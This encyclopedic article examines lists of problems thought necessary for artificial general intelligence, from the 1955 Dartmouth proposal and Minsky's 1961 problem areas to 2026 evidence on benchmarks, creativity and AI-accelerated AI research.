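# Research areas judged central to artificial general intelligence and their progress over time

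## What a list of necessary problems claims, and how progress on it can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not AGI. The aim goes back to the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name, and older writers call it "human-level AI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and then to Shane Legg, who independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

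Researchers still disagree about the details of the definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that proposed "levels of AGI", reviews nine definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which leaves out any ability that earns no money. Legg and Goertzel's version, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is closer to the definition above, but it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Some definitions also require physical work or the ability to learn new tasks.

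Dividing a goal this broad into parts gives researchers somewhere to start. One group can work on vision and another on language, and each can tell whether this year's program does better than last year's. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, describes three ways of getting from parts to a whole. Some projects build the abilities separately and connect them, some design the overall architecture first and fill in its modules, and some start from a single core technique and extend it. Parts also help with diagnosis. Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate each mental faculty, because an overall judgment of a system does not show where it is weak.

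Anyone who publishes such a breakdown as a list of what AGI requires is claiming that there will be no AGI without the listed parts, not just that they are worth studying.

### Capabilities, methods and test tasks

Such lists often mix different kinds of item. A capability is something a system can do, such as use language. A method is a way of building the system, such as logic. A test task is something an examiner sets to check for a capability. Shapiro's late-1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* lists natural language and vision, which are capabilities, alongside search and knowledge representation, which are closer to methods. Knowledge representation means storing what a system knows in a formal symbolic language. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed a list made up entirely of test tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing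 a bug-free program of 10,000 lines.

Language is an example of how far the three can diverge. For decades the obvious method was a parser, a program that applies explicit rules of grammar to a sentence. One rule might be that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another that a noun phrase can be an article followed by a noun. Applied to "the dog chased the cat", the rules yield a tree that shows who chased whom, and other parts of the system then work from the tree. A parser can do this correctly without any information about what a dog is.

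The systems that now converse fluently came from a different method, neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following grammar rules written by linguists. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. A training procedure sets the strengths. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units, each layer working on the output of the one before. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers first train to predict the next word of a text, and then train further to answer questions, reason and act.

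The best-known test task for language is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, or Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and has to tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. Participants chose the LLM GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual person. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that spots keywords and returns stock phrases, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, an LLM that can translate, summarise and write code, 21% of the time. The test did not separate the trivial program from the capable one, presumably because GPT-4o did little to hide that it was a machine. Morris and colleagues had already objected that the Turing test often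 shows how easy people are to fool.

"Solve language" could mean giving a machine the ability to use language, perfecting a parser or passing a language test, and a researcher could do any one of these without the others.

### What "necessary" commits its author to

Calling X necessary for AGI means that there can be no AGI without X. A single example of AGI without X would refute the claim, but repeated failures to build AGI without X can't prove it, because a method nobody has tried yet might succeed.

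An undisputed AGI that lacked X would disprove the claim that AGI needs X, but no undisputed AGI exists. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition or a test. So in practice, researchers have to check necessity claims one ability at a time. For example, one argument is that AGI needs language, that language needs a parser with explicit rules, and that AGI therefore needs such a parser. A system that uses language well without one shows that the second step is false. The parser might still be necessary for something else, but that would require a new argument.

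Gubrud's definition of AGI required systems that rival the brain in complexity. Today's leading models do not depend on humanlike learning, and Morris and colleagues take these models' success as a sign that AGI need not copy the brain's processes.

One can resist a refutation like this by denying either that the system really has the ability or that it really lacks X. On the first point, Wang warns that people who say a system has a capability have often seen one instance of it, not general proficiency. On the second, an LLM has no hand-written grammar, but Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that predicting the next word well requires a grasp of grammar. LLMs are therefore a counterexample to the claim that language needs a hand-written grammar, but not to the weaker claim that it needs grammatical knowledge in some form. The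 weaker claim is harder to refute but much less useful to someone deciding what to build.

Some items on a list are therefore more likely than others to prove unnecessary. If AGI means matching people across cognitive tasks, language is necessary more or less by definition, so no experiment will overturn that. The claim that a particular method is necessary is a prediction about engineering, which could be wrong. Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can do, not how it does it, but they still think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines.

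Even if every problem on a list is necessary for AGI, solving them all may not be sufficient, because the list could leave out something else that AGI requires. Morris and colleagues note that a system that fails some of Marcus's tasks may well not be an AGI, but that it is unclear whether a system that passes them all is one.

Finally, a problem can drop off the agenda because someone solves it or because it stops mattering. Machines became able to hold a conversation without anyone having written a complete grammar of English. A list that included the grammar would still have to mark it unfinished, but readers would learn almost nothing from that about how well machines use language.

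### AI-complete tasks

Researchers have also claimed that solving certain problems would be sufficient for AGI. Such problems are usually called "AI-complete", an informal term for tasks thought to be as hard as building AGI itself. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives two examples in its entry for the term: seeing as well as a human, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence these tasks seemed to need, although both look like self-contained modules.

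Shapiro gives an argument for each area he considers AI-complete. Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. An ultimate learning machine could simply go to school. Robots have to cope with new circumstances, so they must solve problems and learn. Knowledge representation and reasoning together are, in his view, both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The argument for vision holds if we read "interpreting" an image broadly enough, but not for a narrower reading or a narrower program, and the other arguments work the same way.

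Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried in 2012 to turn the slang into mathematics, on the model of the theory that classifies computing problems by difficulty. He imagines a "Human Oracle", a function that can compute anything that any human mind can. A problem C is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. The Human Oracle can solve C.
2. An algorithm can convert every problem the Human Oracle can solve into a case of C in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

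The Turing test meets both conditions, because a judge can put any problem to the machine as a question and compare the reply with the known answer. Chess does not, because a position on the board holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. Writing programs from ordinary descriptions is classed as "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. A perfect programmer could write a program to answer the judge, but it was not known whether humans could complete some assignments, such as "write a program to pass the Turing test".

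Yampolskiy's proof holds only for a test in which the judge may ask anything and the machine always answers at a human level. Five minutes of chat tests far less than that, so GPT-4.5's result does not make it an AGI by his reasoning. There is a similar gap with machine translation, which is on his list of likely candidates. LLMs can translate, but most people have not concluded that AGI is here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has, and he tells Musser that language is "AGI-complete" because a model that has mastered it can take on an open-ended range of requests. Musser notes that people work differently, since brain damage can destroy a person's language and leave mathematics and chess intact. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

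### Four ways of judging progress

The simplest method is retrospective review: take an old list and decide, item by item, what researchers have since achieved. Its main weakness is that the standard for what counts as AI changes. Shapiro gives the example of SAINT, which James Slagle wrote in the early 1960s. It was the first program that could solve symbolic integration problems at the level of first-year calculus, and it counted as AI at the time. Once commercial software could do much more, many people stopped regarding such programs as products of AI research, so the field, Shapiro writes, "is left with only its failures". A reviewer who has absorbed the new standard will see less progress than there was. Recently there has also been pressure to see more progress than there was. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between machine and human after every advance, while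 the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

Grading against criteria fixes the standard in advance, but the choice of criteria can determine the verdict. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The systems met the definition based on task performance, but not those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or efficiency in learning new skills. The economic definition could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact pattern of verdicts deserves less trust than the finding that they differed.

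How the grades are combined also matters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on ten human cognitive domains, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average hides imbalances between domains. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory would average 90%, even though it could not remember instructions from the day before.

Benchmarks measure progress with a score instead of a grader's judgment. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so a better model could score only slightly higher. More seriously, a score may not measure the capability in the benchmark's name. Burnell and colleagues list several causes: the system may have seen the answers during training (contamination),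 the tasks may not isolate the ability in question, and the same system may give different answers to the same question.

The set-up around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its tools, but acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even saturating it would not prove AGI.

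The remaining method is to ask experts. They can weigh evidence that no test captures, but their answers vary widely with the wording of the question. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, is 2116. Surveys also define the same term differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives another definition of high-level machine intelligence common in expert surveys, under which the machine need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

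## The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and its review in 2006

The field's first list of problems is in the Dartmouth proposal. In August 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, and three co-authors asked for money to bring ten people together for two months the following summer. The co-authors were Marvin Minsky, whose doctoral thesis was on neural nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a precise enough description of any feature of intelligence would let a machine simulate it. The four men thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of their problems in one summer.

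The Dartmouth proposal called its seven entries "some aspects of the artificial intelligence problem". It did not argue that each was necessary for AI or that the seven together would be enough.

### The seven aspects

**Automatic computers.** The Dartmouth proposal argued that if a machine can do a job, a computer can be programmed to simulate that machine. It said that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

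**Using a language.** The Dartmouth proposal speculated that people do much of their thinking by manipulating words according to rules for reasoning and guessing. On this view, forming a generalisation means adopting a new word and rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences. For instance, someone who adopts the word "mammal" also adopts the rules that a whale is a mammal and that a mammal has warm blood. The proposal acknowledged that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples.

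**Neuron nets.** The question was how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Several groups, including Minsky's and Rochester's, had partial results, and the proposal called for more theoretical work on the problem.

**Theory of the size of a calculation.** If a machine can check mechanically whether a proposed answer to a problem is right, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in turn, but this quickly becomes hopeless. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible answers, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years. The Dartmouth proposal called for a measure of how efficient a calculation is, so that such methods could be ruled out on principle. That measure required a theory of how complex different functions are, which Shannon and McCarthy had begun to develop.

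**Self-improvement.** The Dartmouth proposal says that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things "which may best be described as self-improvement". It calls some existing schemes for this worth further study but describes none. It presents self-improvement as something an intelligent machine would do, but doesn't make clear whether researchers must build it first.

**Abstractions.** The Dartmouth proposal suggested classifying the kinds of abstraction and describing how a machine could form them from sensory and other data. It said some kinds could be defined clearly and others less clearly.

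**Randomness and creativity.** The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by including some randomness, which intuition must guide, as in an educated guess. The proposal called this conjecture attractive but clearly incomplete.

Each obstacle the Dartmouth proposal names in its seven entries is a missing idea, such as a theory, a precise formulation or a better program. None of the entries mentions a shortage of examples for a machine to learn from.

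### AI@50

Dartmouth held a fiftieth-anniversary conference, AI@50, in July 2006. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave $200,000 and asked for a report on whether the original challenges had proved easier or harder than researchers first thought, and why. The speakers covered research areas such as learning, search, vision, robotics and game playing rather than the proposal's seven aspects, so they didn't judge progress on each aspect. Two of those areas, vision and robotics, were not separate items in the 1955 proposal.

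Five of the original participants returned in 2006. McCarthy said the 1956 project had disappointed him as a collaboration, because people had come at different times and mostly kept to their own research. He still thought important work came out of the period, above all the Logic Theory Machine, a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. Minsky, who had co-written the proposal, recalled that he gave up early on neural nets, one of its topics, because he became convinced that other approaches would get further. Ray Solomonoff had gone to Dartmouth in 1956 hoping to persuade everyone that machine learning was important, but the group did not agree on a general theory of learning, and the field still had none in 2006.

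The sharpest dispute at the conference was over the proposal's language entry. Ronald Brachman argued that its central idea, that thought consists of manipulating words by rules, had been a common basis for much of AI since, and McCarthy still favoured an approach based on logic. David Mumford replied that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced "brittle logic". Eugene Charniak said of his own area, "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." Peter Norvig gave the example of statistical programs that could by then translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

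This partly answers DARPA. Language had clearly proved harder than expected in 1955, but the speakers disagreed about whether the goal itself was hard or researchers had spent decades on a hard route to it. Minsky's complaint that AI researchers publish only their successes is also relevant, because it is difficult to tell a hard problem from a bad method without a record of what failed.

The participants also made forecasts for 2056. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by then but not assured, and Oliver Selfridge thought it would not arrive. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination. Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off and worried more about their political misuse. Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years (by 2031), and many in the audience disagreed. He was right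 about a short version of the test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 in Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations. A longer test with expert judges would be much harder.

### Language, neuron nets and abstractions since 2006

Large language models (LLMs) can do most of what the proposal's language entry called for, if the entry is read as a request for a capability. The proposal's guess about method has held up less well. Nobody supplies an LLM with rules for which sentences imply which, yet an LLM given an invented word and a definition can usually use the word correctly and draw sensible conclusions from sentences that contain it. This is close to what the proposal meant by forming a generalisation, except that the "rules" exist only as connection strengths the network has learned. The proposal's other guess, that much of thought consists of manipulating words, looks better than it did in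 2006, because many LLMs do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps in words. Shannon had already published experiments on predicting the next letter of English text in 1951, but the proposal did not connect that work to the language problem.

Neuron nets were a method, which the proposal presented as a question about how to arrange neurons. Training turned out to matter more than arrangement. In trained image networks, researchers find early-layer units that respond to edges and later-layer units that respond to things like faces, though nobody designed either kind by hand. McCarthy and his colleagues had expected more theory to make progress possible, but engineers got large networks to work first, and there is still no complete theory of why they learn as well as they do.

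This also affects the abstractions entry, because a network that forms concepts from examples is forming abstractions from data. Engineers don't use the classification of abstractions that the Dartmouth proposal suggested when they build these networks. Later researchers used puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI to try to measure how well the networks abstract.

Engineers can precisely describe how a conversational system is trained, but not conversation itself. This arguably vindicates the founding conjecture, since the whole system is still a program that someone wrote, but the 1955 proposal seems to have meant a piece-by-piece description of intelligence.

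### The size of a calculation

The theory of efficiency requested in the proposal became a branch of mathematics called complexity theory. Complexity theorists measure a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The proposal's "well-defined problem", for which a machine can test any proposed answer, nearly matches the definition of NP, which also requires that the test take only polynomial time.

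In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that some problems in NP are as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open in late 2026. If P and NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of these hardest problems in polynomial time.

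The Dartmouth proposal asked for a criterion that would exclude blind search, and complexity theory provided one. The theory mattered much less for progress toward AGI, and engineers built LLMs without knowing whether P equals NP. Complexity theory is mostly about guarantees that hold for every input, including the worst one, whereas an LLM guarantees nothing and is useful because it often gets the answer right on the inputs people actually give it.

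### Self-improvement

J. Storrs Hall gave a talk on self-improvement at AI@50. In the published version, he noted that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Sceptics called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy".

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work of building their successors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For each day its research staff worked, their AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) worked 3.1 eight-hour days. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and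 people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

In November OpenAI followed up with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on where agents succeed and where they fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Research tasks that would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
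|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The September definition of an "intern" allows for human direction, so a system can qualify by doing some jobs that last days even if it fails at most afternoon-long jobs when working alone. OpenAI found that in the six months before that report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

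Completed tasks are only an indirect sign of better models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the improvement directly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

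The factor of two is uncertain. It comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores, and Lorica notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models to the data gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with a majority of its most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

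If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to make up the whole difference. Suppose algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, one unit each per year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with computing power still contributing one, takes three units from algorithms. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, the same sum gives a factor of 2.5. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.
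2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula makes the output proportional to the square root of their product. With experiments held fixed, labour must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so holding the faster pace takes ever more labour. This brings Cotra to a rough guess of tenfold.

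Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits. But people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and weighting labour and experiments differently in the second step would change the answer a lot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These forecasters follow AI research closely and were still too cautious, as most of Kurzweil's audience may have been in 2006.

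The models help people build better models, which is not self-improvement in the 1955 sense of a machine that improves itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Opinions differ on whether the process will become self-sustaining. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, and METR found no obvious bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the new bottleneck and take up more of researchers' time, and it names computing power as another limit.

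### Creativity

The best evidence on creativity comes from mathematics, where experts can say whether a result is new and correct. For a given number of points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart depends on how the points are arranged. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus with one diagonal of length one gives five. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

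This result is hard to attribute to "unimaginative competent thinking", the 1955 proposal's term for thinking that isn't creative. Competent mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, and nobody had an answer for the model to copy. More's forecast about imagination looks doubtful, at least for mathematics. Writing poetry or choosing a research question would be a different test, because neither produces a proof that anyone can check.

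The result is less informative about randomness. An LLM normally writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. This is close to the proposal's idea of randomness guided by intuition, with learned probabilities in place of intuition. The randomness is also useful in practice because repeated attempts at a problem differ, and one of them may work. But to show that randomness separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking, someone would have to compare the same system with and without it, which a single disproof can't do. The model may instead have succeeded because it knew more mathematics and could follow more lines of argument than any one person.

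### Problems, methods and machine capacity

Four of the entries are capabilities one would still expect of an AGI: language, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. Neuron nets are a method, the theory of calculation is a tool for researchers, and automatic computers are equipment. The proposal also included guesses about method for two of the capabilities, linking language to rules and creativity to randomness. The guess about rules delayed researchers more, because so many of them built on it.

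The claim that programming was the major obstacle turned out to be wrong as stated, because the machines of 1955 could not have run the method that eventually worked, however they were programmed. The IBM 704, one of the most powerful computers of the mid-1950s, could do about 12,000 additions a second and hold about 33,000 numbers in its main memory. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion connection strengths, and training it took roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, which would have taken a 704 some 800 billion years.

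A much more efficient method that nobody has found may exist, but the main memory of a 704 held only about 150 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel, which is very little room for what an adult knows about the world.

The Dartmouth proposal was right that better hardware alone would not be enough. Algorithms improve every year and get more out of the same machines, and if METR is right about Anthropic, the latest acceleration came mainly from better algorithms rather than faster growth in training compute. But researchers find those algorithms through experiments that need large computers, so the shortage of machine capacity in 1955 was also one reason nobody knew what to program.

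## Minsky's five problem areas of 1961

McCarthy and his Dartmouth co-authors, including Marvin Minsky, had asked for a theory that would rule out blind search. In January 1961, Minsky's article *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. This was the field's next influential list, and Minsky organised it around how much computation search requires.

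The article treats most of these areas as ways to search more efficiently than by trying every possible answer. Pattern recognition lets a machine classify a problem and try only the methods that suit that class. Learning lets it start with whatever worked on similar problems before. Planning lets it replace the original search with several much smaller ones. Induction, which means forming general statements about the world from limited experience, fits this description less well. Minsky expected machines to need it once they had to handle broad classes of problems.

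Minsky noted that he had left logic and language out of his five areas. The areas he listed are closer to methods than to capabilities.

### Search and hill climbing

Minsky estimated that a complete search of checkers involves about 10<sup>40</sup> move choices, and one of chess about 10<sup>120</sup>. He argued that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to finish the chess search, so better hardware alone would not be enough.

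One way to search less is hill climbing. Suppose a machine has *n* adjustable numbers and a score that depends on them. It nudges each number, measures how much the score changes, moves all the numbers a short way in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats until no small change raises the score. The work of finding that direction grows only in proportion to *n*, whereas trying ten values of each number in every combination would take 10<sup>*n*</sup> attempts.

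A hill-climbing program can get stuck on a minor peak, but Minsky thought that finding any peak was usually the harder problem. He described a "mesa phenomenon" in many difficult problems, where a small change makes either no difference or a huge one, so the landscape consists of flat areas separated by cliffs. A combination lock is an extreme case, because getting three of four digits right has the same result as getting none right. Minsky doubted that hill climbing, or any other single mechanism, would produce an efficient general problem solver, but he allowed that hill climbing might work on such problems with a better way of deciding which attempts count as close to each other.

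### Recognition by lists of properties

A machine has to recognise what kind of thing it is dealing with before it can choose a suitable method. It could compare a printed letter with a stored template, after adjusting for size and position. Minsky preferred lists of properties, because no template can represent "figures with an even number of separate parts". Each property is a yes-or-no test, such as "has only straight edges", "is in one piece" or "contains a loop". A square passes all three and gets the code 1, 1, 1, while a circle gets 0, 1, 1. With *n* tests, a machine can distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> groups.

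A single test rarely settles the matter, so the machine has to combine them. For each class it multiplies three things:

- how common the class is;
- for each property the figure has, the probability that a member of the class has it;
- for each property the figure lacks, the probability that a member of the class lacks it.

It then picks the class with the highest product. Suppose that O's and X's are equally common, that 90% of handwritten O's contain a loop and 20% contain a straight line, and that 10% of handwritten X's contain a loop and 90% contain a straight line. A character with a loop and no straight line scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as an O and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 as an X. This method assumes that, within a class, having one property makes another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the machine might need a number for every combination of properties, which for 50 properties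 is about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers per class.

Inventing useful properties was harder. Oliver Selfridge had suggested that a machine string together random operations on a picture, such as keeping only its edges or corners, and then count the points that remain. It would keep the sequences that helped tell A's from O's and build new ones like them. Minsky thought this work was of the greatest importance, though incomplete. He pointed out that a fixed-length list of properties can't capture every relation between the parts of a scene. He wanted descriptions that use the same procedure to divide a scene into parts and those parts into smaller parts.

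### Credit assignment and Samuel's checkers program

In the simplest kind of learning Minsky described, a machine makes a choice with some probability, and a reward moves that probability a fraction of the way towards 1. This works well if a reward follows each choice, but a game of chess involves a vast number of decisions and only one result. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which decisions deserve credit for that result. A machine could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent of each other.

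Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that was meant to learn to write programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and made each instruction more likely to reappear in the same place if the whole program worked. It solved some very simple problems but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that it makes little sense to reward instructions one at a time, because an instruction is useful only as part of a group.

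Arthur Samuel of IBM had more success with checkers. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the branch with the lowest score and the program the branch with the highest. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as each side's pieces and control of the centre.

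To learn the weights, the program scored the same position twice, once directly with the formula and once by looking ahead. If the formula gave +5 and looking ahead gave +12, the formula had probably underrated the position, so the program shifted weight towards the features that favoured it. The program could therefore learn from every move without waiting for the end of the game.

Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who had programmed it after 8 to 10 hours of machine play. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features. The sense of direction mattered because if he had reversed the sign on the count of pieces, the program would have learned to lose them more and more skilfully. Minsky called the program the outstanding example of a game player that matched average human ability.

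Samuel's checkers program never reached the top level. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that a much improved version still could not outplay masters. He was harsher in an unpublished draft of a third paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). He wrote that the original learning method had soon reached a plateau, that the program had to credit or blame its features "more or less" indiscriminately, and that its improvement was "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure. Samuel had found a way to assign credit to individual moves, but not to the features behind a move.

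### Planning by subgoals

If a problem offers ten choices at each step and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> paths to search. Suppose someone supplies four intermediate goals, evenly spaced along a path to the solution. The machine now needs five searches of four steps each:

5 × 10<sup>4</sup> = 50,000 paths

A computer that tried a million paths a second would need about three million years for the first search and a twentieth of a second for the other five together. In general, a search with *b* choices at each of *d* steps costs *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, and dividing it into *k* equal parts reduces this to *k* × *b*<sup>*d*/*k*</sup>. The saving is so large that the machine can afford to be bad at finding subgoals. If it tried a million useless plans first, at 50,000 paths each, it would still come out ahead by a factor of about two billion. (Minsky's rough figure was ten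 billion.)

Minsky's main suggestion for finding subgoals was to solve a simplified version of the problem first and use its solution as an outline. Mathematicians often do this when they sketch a proof on the assumption that every limit converges, then go back and justify each step. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester used diagrams for a related purpose. By measuring a diagram, a program can check whether a proposed intermediate claim is likely to be true before trying to prove it.

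The General Problem Solver, by Newell, Shaw and Simon, compared the current state with the goal and looked up a method for removing the difference. Given "S and (not-P implies Q)" and asked to derive "(Q or P) and S", it would detect that S was on the wrong side and swap the two halves. Next it would find "implies" where it needed "or", rewrite that part as "P or Q", and then swap P and Q.

### Induction and short descriptions

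Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. The sequence 01010101 might repeat 01 forever or switch to all zeros after the eighth digit. Minsky thought the most promising approach to induction was Ray Solomonoff's, which prefers rules with shorter descriptions.

In its later standard form, the theory gives a weight to every program whose output, when run on some general-purpose computer, begins with the data so far. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict the next digit, one compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the total for those that continue with 1. A program that repeats 01 for eight digits and then switches needs more instructions than one that simply repeats 01, and if these take ten more bits, its weight is only 1/1,024 as large.

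Minsky noted that the weights depend on the choice of computer and that nobody had yet shown how much this mattered. Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov settled much of this in the 1960s. A program for one computer will run on another if a translator comes with it, so changing computers adds at most the translator's length to the program, and that length is fixed however much data there is. A bigger difficulty is that no algorithm can compute the weights exactly, because no algorithm can tell what every program will eventually output. Solomonoff's method is therefore a standard for prediction that real systems can only approximate.

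### The judgments of 1970 and 1973

Within a decade, Minsky thought his divisions no longer described the work. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) told the US military's research agency that they could no longer cleanly separate programs into parts such as pattern recognition, learning and planning. Their example was a robot with a camera and an arm. If a line in the image gradually fades, it may be a reflection and not an edge. A reflection suggests a smooth, shiny surface, which helps identify the object, and identifying the object may change what the arm should do next.

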